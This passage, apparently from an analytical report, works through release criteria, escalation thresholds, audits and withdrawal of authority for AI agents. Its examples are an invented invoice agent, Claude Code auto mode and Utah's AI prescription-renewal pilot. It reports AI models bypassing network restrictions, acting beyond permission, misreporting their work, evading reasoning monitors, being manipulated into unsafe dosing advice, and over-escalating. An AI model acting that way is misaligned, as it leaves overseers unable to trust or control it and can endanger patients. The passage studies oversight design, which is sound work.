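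Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still get a high average. They found far fewer violations among the newest models, and few severe ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem. But they tested each model on only 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs per task. A model with no severe violations in those 130 runs could still have a severe violation rate of 2.3% if all the runs were independent, or about 11% if the five runs of each task count as one.

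Anthropic used a model to grade the flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, which came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. The model scored the severity of the harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that deleting a database at the user's request wouldn't count as a failure by the agent. The shares given earlier, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, count only unrequested harm rated 7 or above. A share above a cutoff is a better measure than an average score, since many trivial incidents can't add up to a serious one. Anthropic says the gap between the two modes held at every severity level it tested.

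Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which weakens the comparison considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and serious harm occurred in 63 sessions of each group. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode had prevented nothing. Something similar could happen if auto-mode sessions run longer and attract more flags for harmless reasons. The bias could also favor manual mode. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so outsiders can't rule out such a bias or calculate confidence intervals for the two rates. Both percentages also omit any harm the safety systems didn't flag.

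The grading model is another source of error. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization (2026)*, which tests whether agents exceed their authority, reports that its model grader agreed with a person on 97% of those judgements in a validation sample. That is good enough for measuring a common failure, but not for a rare one. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions contain a serious violation and the grader wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It would produce about 300 false reports, and only about one report in 30 would be genuine.

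The disagreement in that test arose because a model can treat background information as permission where a person reads the user's request more narrowly. Auto mode's classifier makes a similar mistake in most of the misses Anthropic examined. If the grader and the classifier both infer consent too readily, the grader will approve some of the same actions the classifier let through, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Anthropic advises calibrating model graders closely against human experts and letting the graders answer "Unknown" when they lack the information to decide.

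### Reviewing escalated cases and closed cases

After release, the two kinds of error leave different evidence. Every escalation reaches a person, so a team can count how many were unnecessary. To do this, it needs a record of what the agent would have done, made before the reviewer decides. A second reviewer who can't see the agent's answer should also decide a sample of the cases, because the first reviewer may have just accepted the agent's answer.

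The threshold can be right even when a high share of escalations are unnecessary. In agent A's doubtful group, 152 of 160 invoices are fit to pay, so 95% of those escalations would be unnecessary. Each is still worth making, since it costs $5 and avoids an expected loss of $25. A more useful check is to group escalations by the agent's confidence and see whether its answers were right more often than the threshold requires. If the agent would have been right on 99.8% of the invoices it escalated at 98% confidence, it is underconfident and the company is wasting reviews.

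Missed escalations are harder to find because nobody looks at a case the agent has closed. Complaints reveal some of them, such as when a supplier hasn't been paid, but a supplier who has been paid twice may not call. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. A fall in complaints could therefore mean the agent has improved or that its mistakes have become harder to notice.

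The remedy is to check a random sample of closed cases. Out of 10,000 invoices a month, agent A pays 7,600, 100 of them wrongly. Suppose a clerk checks 300 of the paid invoices, at a cost of $1,500, and finds 4 wrong payments. The estimated error rate is 1.3%, with an interval of about 0.5% to 3.4%, so there could be about 40 to 260 wrong payments that month. This estimate is imprecise but much better than none, and it improves as monthly samples accumulate.

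The team can get a more precise estimate from the same 300 checks by sampling riskier payments more heavily. If the clerk checks 150 of the 1,600 doubtful payments and 150 of the 6,000 safe ones, and the team scales up each group's result separately, the estimate is about as precise as one from 465 checks chosen at random. The safe group still needs some checks because it contains the agent's confident mistakes, which a team that inspects only low-confidence cases would miss.

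Auditors miss errors too, so if the clerk spots only half of the bad payments, the measured error rate will be half the true rate. The team can estimate how many the clerk misses by slipping some invoices it knows to be bad into the sample and counting how many the clerk finds. If the clerk finds 10 of 20, the team should roughly double its estimate of the error rate, although with only 20 planted invoices the clerk's true catch rate could be from about 30% to 70%.

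Sampling also becomes less informative as the agent improves. If agent A escalates all its doubtful invoices, it pays only the 6,000 safe ones each month, and 20 of those payments are wrong. A check of 300 would then find no errors in about 37% of months, even if the clerk never missed one. A manager might cut the audit after a clean month, but by the rule of three, that result is consistent with an error rate as high as 1%, three times the true rate.

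## Release criteria, and how an agent's authority is widened or withdrawn

The invoice company writes down four release conditions for the agent before looking at any test results. Suppose it then tests agent A, which is set to escalate whenever its confidence is below 99%.

| Condition (invented figures) | Agent A's result |
|---|---|
| The agent has no permission to change bank details | Met: its account can only read supplier records |
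| It makes no payment above its limit in 3,000 hard test cases | Met: none |
| At most 0.5% of the payments it makes within the limit are wrong | Met: 0.33% (2 of 600) |
| Unnecessary escalations are at most 30% of all invoices at launch, and 15% later | Missed: 30.2% (302 of 1,000) |

A technician can check the ban by inspecting the account. Testing the spending limit requires hard cases, such as a large bill split in two or an email claiming that a director has raised the limit. The payment system can reject any single payment above the limit, so testers mainly look for ways around that control. If the agent passes every case and the cases are independent, the result implies a failure rate below about 0.1% on such cases.

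The 0.5% limit on wrong payments is based on the action threshold. If the agent is at least 99% likely to be right about each payment it makes, at most 1% should be wrong on average. The limit is half that, to allow for overconfidence. At 0.5%, the expected loss per payment is $2.50, half the cost of a review.

The escalation limits depend on reviewers' time. If the agent unnecessarily escalates 30% of invoices, on top of the 10% or so that do need a person, reviewers must check 400 of every 1,000 invoices, which takes 40 hours. The clerk in the earlier example had 32 hours, so the company needs temporary help at launch. At 15%, the reviews take 25 hours, which leaves the clerk enough spare time to answer urgent cases quickly.

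Agent A misses the last condition by two invoices. The company shouldn't change the limit after seeing the result, but it could grant an exception with an expiry date, since the two extra reviews cost $10. Nobody should be able to waive the ban on changing bank details on similar grounds.

### What a single weighted score would conceal

The company could instead weight each kind of failure by its cost and release the agent with the lowest total. Agent A costs $3,000 per 1,000 invoices (all figures here are invented). Suppose agent C makes the same two wrong payments but escalates only 150 invoices, so it costs $1,750. C can also edit supplier records, and once in 100,000 invoices it wrongly changes a supplier's bank details, which costs $45,500. That adds an average of $455 per 1,000 invoices and brings C's total to $2,205, so the company would choose C over A.

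At 10,000 invoices a month, C would wrongly change a supplier's bank details about once every ten months. The company that chose it probably wouldn't know this in advance, because a test of 3,000 invoices has a 97% chance of showing no such change. The score also doesn't show that C is cheap because it escalates less, not because it has access to supplier records. If the company removed that access and paid a clerk $100 to handle the 20 requests to change bank details in every 1,000 invoices, C's cost would fall to $1,850.

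Both error rates also need limits, because an agent that always escalates would take no wrong autonomous actions, and one that always pays would make no unnecessary escalations. A weighted score is still useful for choosing between agents that meet all four conditions.

Separate conditions do create sharp cutoffs, and chance can put an agent on either side of them. In a test of 3,000 payments, an agent whose true error rate is 0.33% would exceed the 0.5% limit about one time in 20. An agent with twice that rate would pass about one time in six. A team can reasonably run more tests after a narrow result, but it should decide beforehand how many, or it may keep testing until the agent passes.

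### From suggesting to acting alone

GitLab, which makes software for developers, describes autonomy as widening in stages. The agent starts by suggesting what to do, then does the work subject to a person's approval, and eventually acts alone within set limits while people handle exceptions. GitLab advises setting an explicit success rate that the agent must reach, over enough cases, before each step up. Utah's programme for automated prescription renewals has comparable phases.

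| Stage | What the invoice agent does | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Recommends paying or holding each invoice; a clerk decides and pays | At most 0.5% of its recommendations to pay are wrong, judged against decisions by clerks who haven't seen them |
| Act with approval | Prepares each payment; a clerk approves it | The agent meets all four release conditions and never retries a refused payment by another route; clerks catch most of the bad invoices planted among the real ones |
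| Act within limits | Pays alone when it is at least 99% sure and the bill is within its limit | Audits of closed cases stay within 0.5% before the company raises the limit or adds new types of supplier |

GitLab's suggested measures include how often people accept the agent's output, which is weak evidence if they aren't checking it. Suppose an agent is wrong 5% of the time, and its reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. If they never refuse a correct proposal, they will accept 99.3% of what the agent proposes. GitLab also warns about rubber-stamping, and says a checkpoint that nobody exercises is worse than none. This is why the table includes independent decisions and planted errors.

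GitLab describes a company that introduced AI review of code changes. The first version was noisy and sometimes wrong, and engineers stopped trusting it. The company then tried commercial tools with a few teams, found that they caught problems people had missed, and expanded their use. Later it let an agent attempt fixes before anyone looked at them, though a person still did the final validation. GitLab gives no error rates, so the case shows the order of the steps but not how much evidence was enough for each one.

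The invoice agent can't cut unnecessary escalations from 30% to 15% and stay within the limit on wrong payments just by lowering its threshold. Agent A originally paid the 160 doubtful invoices too, and its unnecessary escalations were 15%, but 1.3% of its payments were wrong, well over the limit. To meet both conditions, the agent has to get better at telling good invoices from bad ones, perhaps by matching each invoice to a delivery record.

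### A separate decision for each kind of action

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, which he summarises in an article for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, adds a written record of these decisions. It has five levels. At Manual, a person does all the work, and at Advisory, the AI only recommends. At Supervised, a person approves each action in advance. At Conditional, the AI acts within limits and people handle exceptions, and at Independent, people only audit its actions afterwards. Zeltser groups an agent's actions into read, write, send, spend and delete, and assigns a level to each kind. The entries for the invoice agent might look like this.

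| Kind of action | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up a purchase order | Independent |
| Write | Add a note to an invoice | Conditional |
| Write | Change a supplier's bank details | Manual |
| Send | Ask a supplier for a missing order number | Supervised |
| Spend | Pay a bill within the limit | Conditional |
| Delete | Remove a duplicate supplier record | Advisory |

"Write" needs two rows because a mistake in a bank account would do much more harm than a mistake in a note. A team that didn't subdivide the five groups would have to either restrict the agent's ability to write notes or let it change bank details freely.

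Zeltser's main example is an agent that removes phishing emails from employees' mailboxes. A person should approve each removal if the agent deletes the emails permanently, but it can handle routine removals alone if it moves them to a quarantine from which an administrator can restore them. The invoice company could similarly hold its agent's payments until the next morning so that a clerk can cancel them. The delay protects the company only if somebody checks the list of payments before it goes to the bank.

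### Withdrawal triggers and error budgets

In Zeltser's scheme, an agent can lose its autonomy, and every grant of autonomy has an expiry date. He gives the example of withdrawing autonomy after an agent removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. A fixed count like this is easy to apply but has to suit the volume of work. Suppose the company can accept one wrong removal in 10,000. An agent that performs exactly at that rate and removes 5,000 messages a quarter would reach that count in about 9% of quarters. If it removed 50,000, it would reach it in about 96% of them.

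Software reliability engineers handle this problem with an error budget, a practice that Google popularised. A team sets a target for its service, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the remaining 0.1% is the budget for failures. While some budget remains, developers can release new features and accept that some will cause faults. Once it is gone, they stop releasing features and work on reliability until the service meets its target again. Developers and operations staff agree the rule in advance, so they don't have to argue about each release.

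For the invoice agent, a budget of 0.5% on 6,000 payments a month allows 30 wrong payments. At its tested rate, agent A would make about 20. If its error rate rose to 1.3%, it would use up the budget in about 11 days, and the company could return it to the approval stage without waiting for the end of the month.

The invoice company has to estimate its wrong payments from an audit, whereas a web server records every failed request. If a clerk audits 300 of the 6,000 payments, each error found represents about 20, so two would suggest that the agent had exceeded its error budget. But even if Agent A's error rate hadn't changed, the audit would find two or more errors by chance in about a quarter of months. The company should therefore audit more payments if it finds two errors, and withdraw the agent's authority if the larger sample confirms the problem.

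Unused error budget also doesn't justify bad risks. Agent A has about ten errors to spare each month, so it could pay 200 of its doubtful invoices without review and stay within budget. That would save $1,000 in reviews but lose $5,000 in wrong payments. Never-ship failures have no error budget, so a single payment to an unverified account should suspend the agent's power to pay, however few errors it has made that month.

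That suspension should be automatic. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed its network restrictions during training in September 2026. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The invoice agent would make about 85 payments in that much working time.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. When it resumed training in October, it cut off the models' internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. After the earlier Hugging Face breach, it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, and its testers later found weaknesses in almost all of them. A company restoring an agent's authority after an incident could likewise start by giving it less than it had before.

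Withdrawing authority also requires people to take over the work. If a person has to review every invoice, 1,000 invoices take 100 hours, and the clerk has only 32 hours available. A manager will be tempted to ignore the trigger for withdrawal. The company can make the trigger easier to obey by withdrawing authority in parts, for example by lowering the spending limit or sending only new suppliers' invoices to the clerk. It can also arrange temporary staff in advance.

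If escalations rise, the company should find the cause before it changes the threshold. GitLab suggests reading a rise as a sign that the agent is correctly refusing to act beyond its evidence. That may be true when a new type of invoice appears, but the extra cases could still overwhelm the clerk.

### Why a new model or tool reopens the decision

Zeltser would reconsider an agent's autonomy after a significant change to its model, because the agent earned that autonomy with the previous one. OpenAI's advice to developers on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, shows how an upgrade could affect escalations. When a user's intent is unclear, the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI suggests instructing it to make reversible assumptions and carry on, but to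 check before doing anything irreversible. An invoice agent switched to this model might escalate more than before if it kept its old instructions, or less if it were given the suggested ones. Neither change would necessarily make its payments more accurate.

A new tool can add a route to a forbidden outcome without changing the model. If the company gives the agent access to email, it needs to test whether the agent can now persuade a clerk to change bank details, but it doesn't need to repeat every earlier test. A change to the tools mainly affects the bans and the hard cases, while a new model can affect all the results except the permissions on the agent's account.

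### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it after internal tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Rai (2026) notes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with the user.

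The same model had become less prone to "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. This is close to the trade-off between unnecessary escalations and wrong autonomous actions. OpenAI acted as a company with separate release conditions would, and refused to let the gain in persistence make up for the loss of control.

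The decision also shows that a newer version can be worse on a condition that an older one met. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, released weeks earlier, as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 to the public, and on November 17 it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests. According to that summary, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

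OpenAI released a model with a weakness in one of the areas for which it had rejected GPT-6.1. The new weakness may be much milder, since OpenAI's summary compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 and not with the shelved version. Jain's remarks included no numerical standard, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard. The omissions matter to a company using the model because a reviewer may rely on the agent's account of why it stopped.

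### Who decides what is acceptable

At the invoice company, finance staff know what a wrong payment costs, and product staff know how many escalations customers or colleagues will tolerate. Security staff are better placed to find ways around a limit, and lawyers can say which actions the law prohibits. The people who gain most from a release shouldn't have the final say on bans. It is sensible to let the product manager control the escalation limit and let security and legal staff veto anything on the never-ship list. AWS recommends recording who made each oversight decision, when and why, which also helps a company learn from an approval that turns out badly.

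Insurers can also impose conditions. Insurance against payment fraud often requires a company to phone the supplier to verify new bank details, so an agent that skipped the call could lose the company's money and leave the loss uninsured. Even if an insurer is willing to pay for a loss, that doesn't make the loss acceptable to the supplier.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them, through design where possible. The remaining risk must be acceptable in the provider's judgment, both for each hazard and for the system overall, so a low overall risk doesn't make up for an unacceptable risk from one hazard. The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and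 probabilistic thresholds", but the Act doesn't specify what those thresholds should be.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. It doesn't require a person to approve every action, so an agent that acts within limits can comply. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the survey of developers described earlier suggests that awareness alone won't reduce it much.

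These duties were to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Paying suppliers' invoices isn't on the list, so the invoice company probably wouldn't have to follow either article. It could still judge each hazard separately, as Article 9 requires.

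### Commercial pressure and the cost of waiting

Pressure to loosen an agent's limits is strongest when nothing has gone wrong for a while. Staff see unnecessary escalations every day, while serious errors may be rare or undiscovered. Competition adds to the pressure. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 came out days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI rushed the release, and the company had held back GPT-6.1 despite the same rivalry.

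Never widening the agent's limits also costs money. Checking every invoice costs $5,000 per 1,000 invoices, compared with $3,000 for agent A with a 99% threshold. At 10,000 invoices a month, the company spends an extra $20,000 for each month it waits. The extra checking may add little safety. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of bad invoices, approving everything by hand costs about $48,200 per 1,000 invoices, compared with about $45,300 using the agent.

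The value of another month of testing depends on what it might find. Suppose the agent has a hidden fault that would raise its rate of wrong payments from 0.33% to 1.3%, and that the company would take six months to notice, at a cost of about $177,000. If another month of testing would reveal the fault, the delay is worth its $20,000 cost when the chance of such a fault is above about one in nine. That chance should be lower after several months of clean audits, which weakens the case for waiting.

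GitLab proposes that once an agent has met the threshold for a step, reviewers should regularly ask why its autonomy hasn't been widened. That is a good rule for payments within the limit, where the company can measure errors and recover many of the mistaken payments, but it would be a bad one for changes to bank details, because the company would expect a few months without incident even from an agent that was going to make a ruinous change within the year.

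## Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In early results, the system sent doctors many cases it could have handled. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy called this overcaution "appropriate and welcome", according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. However, the same results suggest that the system wrongly acted on its own almost as often as it escalated unnecessarily.

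The system belongs to Doctronic, a telehealth company whose chatbot answers medical questions and can refer people to a physician. A renewal costs the patient $4 (Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). Doctronic processed its first renewals in December 2025 (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

### What the agreement allows

Press accounts of the rules differ, so the contract is the better guide. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) was signed in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Under it, the state agrees not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as the company follows a set procedure.

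A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and applies clinical guidelines to the answers. If a renewal looks appropriate, the pharmacy receives an order for a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply, marked as coming from an AI.

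The case goes to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, or if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can escalate it. If the AI can't match the patient to the prescription, it turns the patient away without a renewal or an escalation and provides an email address for technical support.

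The AI may not write new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew anything outside an approved list of about 190 drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Becker's reports that "pain management drugs" are excluded, which presumably means opioids and other controlled painkillers, since the list includes ibuprofen and naproxen.

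In March, security researchers tricked the chatbot behind the refill service into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The researchers said the flaws persisted after they alerted Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in a status update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely and that "hard stops" prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. A hard stop is the right defence here, since someone who talks the chatbot into recommending methamphetamine still can't get it from a pharmacy, provided that software outside the chatbot enforces the stop. A wrong dose of a permitted drug is harder to rule out,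 because that depends on checking the dose against earlier prescriptions.

Physicians' oversight loosens in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the order goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

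The agreement defines each phase only by the number of patients. It lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum score for moving to the next one. The state can end the agreement at any time, but nobody specified in advance how bad the results would have to be for it to do so.

### Five months of results

In May, the state published data from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and 69% of the escalations, and judged the other 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 cases, this works out as follows:

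| The AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 |

The AI escalated 87 cases needlessly and would have renewed 65 prescriptions against a physician's judgement. If the physicians were always right, its false block rate was about 12% (87 of the 742 cases that were fit to renew) and its miss rate was about 25% (65 of the 258 that weren't).

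Utah's system is not overcautious by the standards of trauma care. Hospitals accept that 25% to 50% of calls for a full trauma team will prove unnecessary, and Utah's 31% falls within that range. But physicians opposed 9% of renewals, which exceeds the 5% limit for under-triage even on the more lenient definition. That limit may be too strict for prescription renewals, since a missed injury is usually worse than a doubtful refill. Even so, having the AI renew more prescriptions would be the wrong way to reduce unnecessary escalations unless it also got better at recognising the cases it now misses.

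It makes sense for the state to welcome overcaution in phase 1, when an unnecessary escalation adds very little work because a physician has to review the case whether or not the AI recommends renewal. In phase 3, the AI will send most renewals without review, so each escalation will take physician time that Doctronic would otherwise save. At a hypothetical rate of $150 an hour, the $4 fee pays for about a minute and a half of that time. Doctronic will then have a financial reason to escalate less, and the state will have to decide whether it still welcomes overcaution.

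Escalations can also harm patients by delaying their medication. The state's memorandum cites estimates that link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The agreement rates don't measure the harm to a patient who has to wait several days for a blood-pressure drug.

### How serious the disagreements were

A physician might object to a renewal because of a gap in the patient's history, or because the patient should have stopped taking the drug. Doctronic graded the disagreements on a published scale of medical risk. After about three months, the state reported that the grades were "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for its Medical Licensing Board, also describes the risk in these cases as generally mild.

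If physicians' disagreements with the AI are all mild, letting it act alone could be reasonable. Physicians oppose 9% of its renewals, so dropping the review saves money only if the average wrong renewal costs less than about 11 reviews. A harmless gap in the paperwork would cost far less than that. But the average depends heavily on rare cases, as it did for the invoice agent. The list includes blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding in a patient who has developed a stomach ulcer, and one such case could outweigh hundreds of minor ones.

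The grades also come from a company with a stake in the results. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, as Fierce Healthcare notes in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the company supplied the risk analysis. The reviewers rejected 9% of renewals, compared with the 3% of permission prompts that Claude Code users reject, so they weren't simply approving everything. Still, they may have missed errors that an independent reviewer who hadn't seen the AI's answer would have caught.

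### What 250 patients can show

By the rule of three, 250 cases without a serious event give an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate of such events, or 120 in 10,000 renewals. If the 1,000 patients in phase 2 also had no serious events, the bound would fall to 0.24%, or 24 in 10,000.

The 1.2% bound covers the whole system if the state follows the agreement, which counts the first 250 patients of any kind. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, describes the rule the same way. Becker's instead reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would give a separate 1.2% bound for each class.

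This difference matters a lot for the riskier drugs. The agreement sorts its list into at least nine classes, including drugs for the heart, for mental health and for preventing blood clots. If 250 patients were spread evenly over nine classes, each would have about 28, and a class could have a clean record in 28 cases even if its serious failure rate were about 10%. Blood thinners would probably have fewer cases than that, and common drugs more. The version in the press is therefore much safer than the one in the contract, and the state should adopt it in writing if it hasn't already.

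A record of no serious incidents in phase 1 is also weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a physician had to authorise every prescription. But phase 1 can measure how often the AI recommended a renewal that would have caused serious harm if nobody had stopped it. The rule of three applies to that count, and only if the reviewers would have recognised the danger.

### The figures to September

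Later data make the results harder to interpret. On October 22, the Utah public radio station KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published figures that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic received 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter.

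That doesn't fit easily with the AI recommending renewal in 72% of cases, which would mean about 1,670 renewals. The 72% probably covers only requests on which the AI made a recommendation. If so, and if "completed" means that the AI recommended a renewal, fewer than about 830 requests reached that point, and about 1,500 ended earlier. Patients may have failed the identity check, asked for a drug that wasn't on the list or given up. These cases wouldn't count as unnecessary escalations, but a patient who was turned away and could safely have had a refill is no better off than one whose request the AI escalated needlessly. To know how cautious the system is, the state needs to count these requests and record why each one ended.

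Among the renewals that physicians reviewed, 13 raised safety concerns serious enough that both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If those 13 came from the 600 or so completed renewals, the rate is at least 2%. Nonalgorithmic also reports Doctronic's public claim of 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events. Both accounts can be true, because a physician can stop a dangerous renewal before it harms anyone. But a 2% rate of safety concerns would matter much more once the AI was sending renewals without review.

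Physicians agreed with about 85% of the AI's decisions overall in the five-month results. Doctronic's 97% doesn't follow from those results, and it may cover a later period or define agreement differently. A 99.2% figure that appeared at the launch is the rate at which Doctronic's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Both of the company's founders were among the study's authors. The study is weak evidence about renewals, because urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

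Fierce Healthcare reported after the May results that the pilot was still in phase 1. The 2,317 requests to September probably came from well over 250 patients, so the state may be counting by drug class, or it may have kept the pilot in phase 1 longer than the agreement required. The original 12 months ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as still open in November, which suggests the state granted the extension.

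### The Medical Licensing Board's objections

On April 20, a majority of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board objected to refills without a licensed practitioner and to the state's failure to consult it before the launch. The signatories also suggested that financial motives had overridden patient safety. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had said at a March meeting that he feared nothing would change "until we have some deaths".

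The state refused, arguing mainly that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician reviewed every decision. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions, although KUER points out that the letter didn't give their overall conclusions. According to News From The States, the state denied having any financial interest in the outcome.

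That is a good answer to a demand for immediate suspension, but it defends only phase 1. The board worries mainly about refills that no physician has considered. Those begin in phase 2, when the review comes after the pharmacy has the order and a patient may already have taken the drug. To answer that objection, the state would need evidence about the AI's own decisions, which the physicians' presence in phase 1 doesn't provide.

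Smith, a family physician, raised a more specific objection in an Associated Press story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said he often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed, so an old prescription may no longer be appropriate. The American Medical Association (AMA) likewise warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". In the same story, Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, said Doctronic had so far been too cautious and had often passed uncontroversial decisions to doctors. Boyd's point doesn't really answer Smith's objection, because an AI can escalate many easy cases and still miss a patient whose condition has changed.

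*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (Reason, 2026) quotes the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, who also warned of a slippery slope from prescriptions to diagnostic tests. The state is expanding its use of pilots. It asked the board to help evaluate about 40 proposals for new ones, and by October it was launching pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. But expansion is harmful only if the state treats success with refills as evidence about other kinds of care.

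### What the AI can't see

The dispute over health records is about whether the AI has enough information to know when to escalate. Surescripts can show that a patient has been collecting a drug, but not that their kidneys have begun to fail or that a specialist told them last week to stop taking it. A full electronic health record might show both. Jaiswal and colleagues, in a JAMA Internal Medicine article that Nonalgorithmic quotes, write, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Making the AI more cautious doesn't solve this, because a patient with a hidden problem can look exactly like one without it.

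The state's memorandum of May 6 considered three responses.

| Option | What happens |
|---|---|
| A: require records | The AI renews only if it can retrieve the patient's record or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment |
| B: encourage records | Doctronic recommends one or the other, and records the reason if the patient declines |
| C: no change | The AI relies on Surescripts and the patient's answers |

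The office recommended B, arguing that ordinary care often falls short of A too. Emergency doctors prescribe without full records, telehealth companies refill prescriptions for people they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The office also worried about access, citing an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

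The memorandum concedes the weakness in the comparison: an emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. It also acknowledges that past records matter most for long-term conditions, which are what Doctronic treats. The 22% overstates the concern about access, because option A would let people without records have a free appointment instead. Some would decline, but the requirement wouldn't shut out everyone without a regular doctor.

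The office also argued that the approved list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most. But the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory results on file before release for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and a blood test for the diuretic chlorthalidone. If these drugs need test results, the list still includes some drugs for which records are important. A better policy would be to require records for these drugs and only encourage them for drugs such as allergy tablets.

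The memorandum partly does this with rules that set the tolerance for error for particular drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned surgery, and a "yes" to any question would send the case to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. The AI could never renew a short tapering course of steroids by itself. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list, and the state has since done so.

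### Who pays for a wrong renewal

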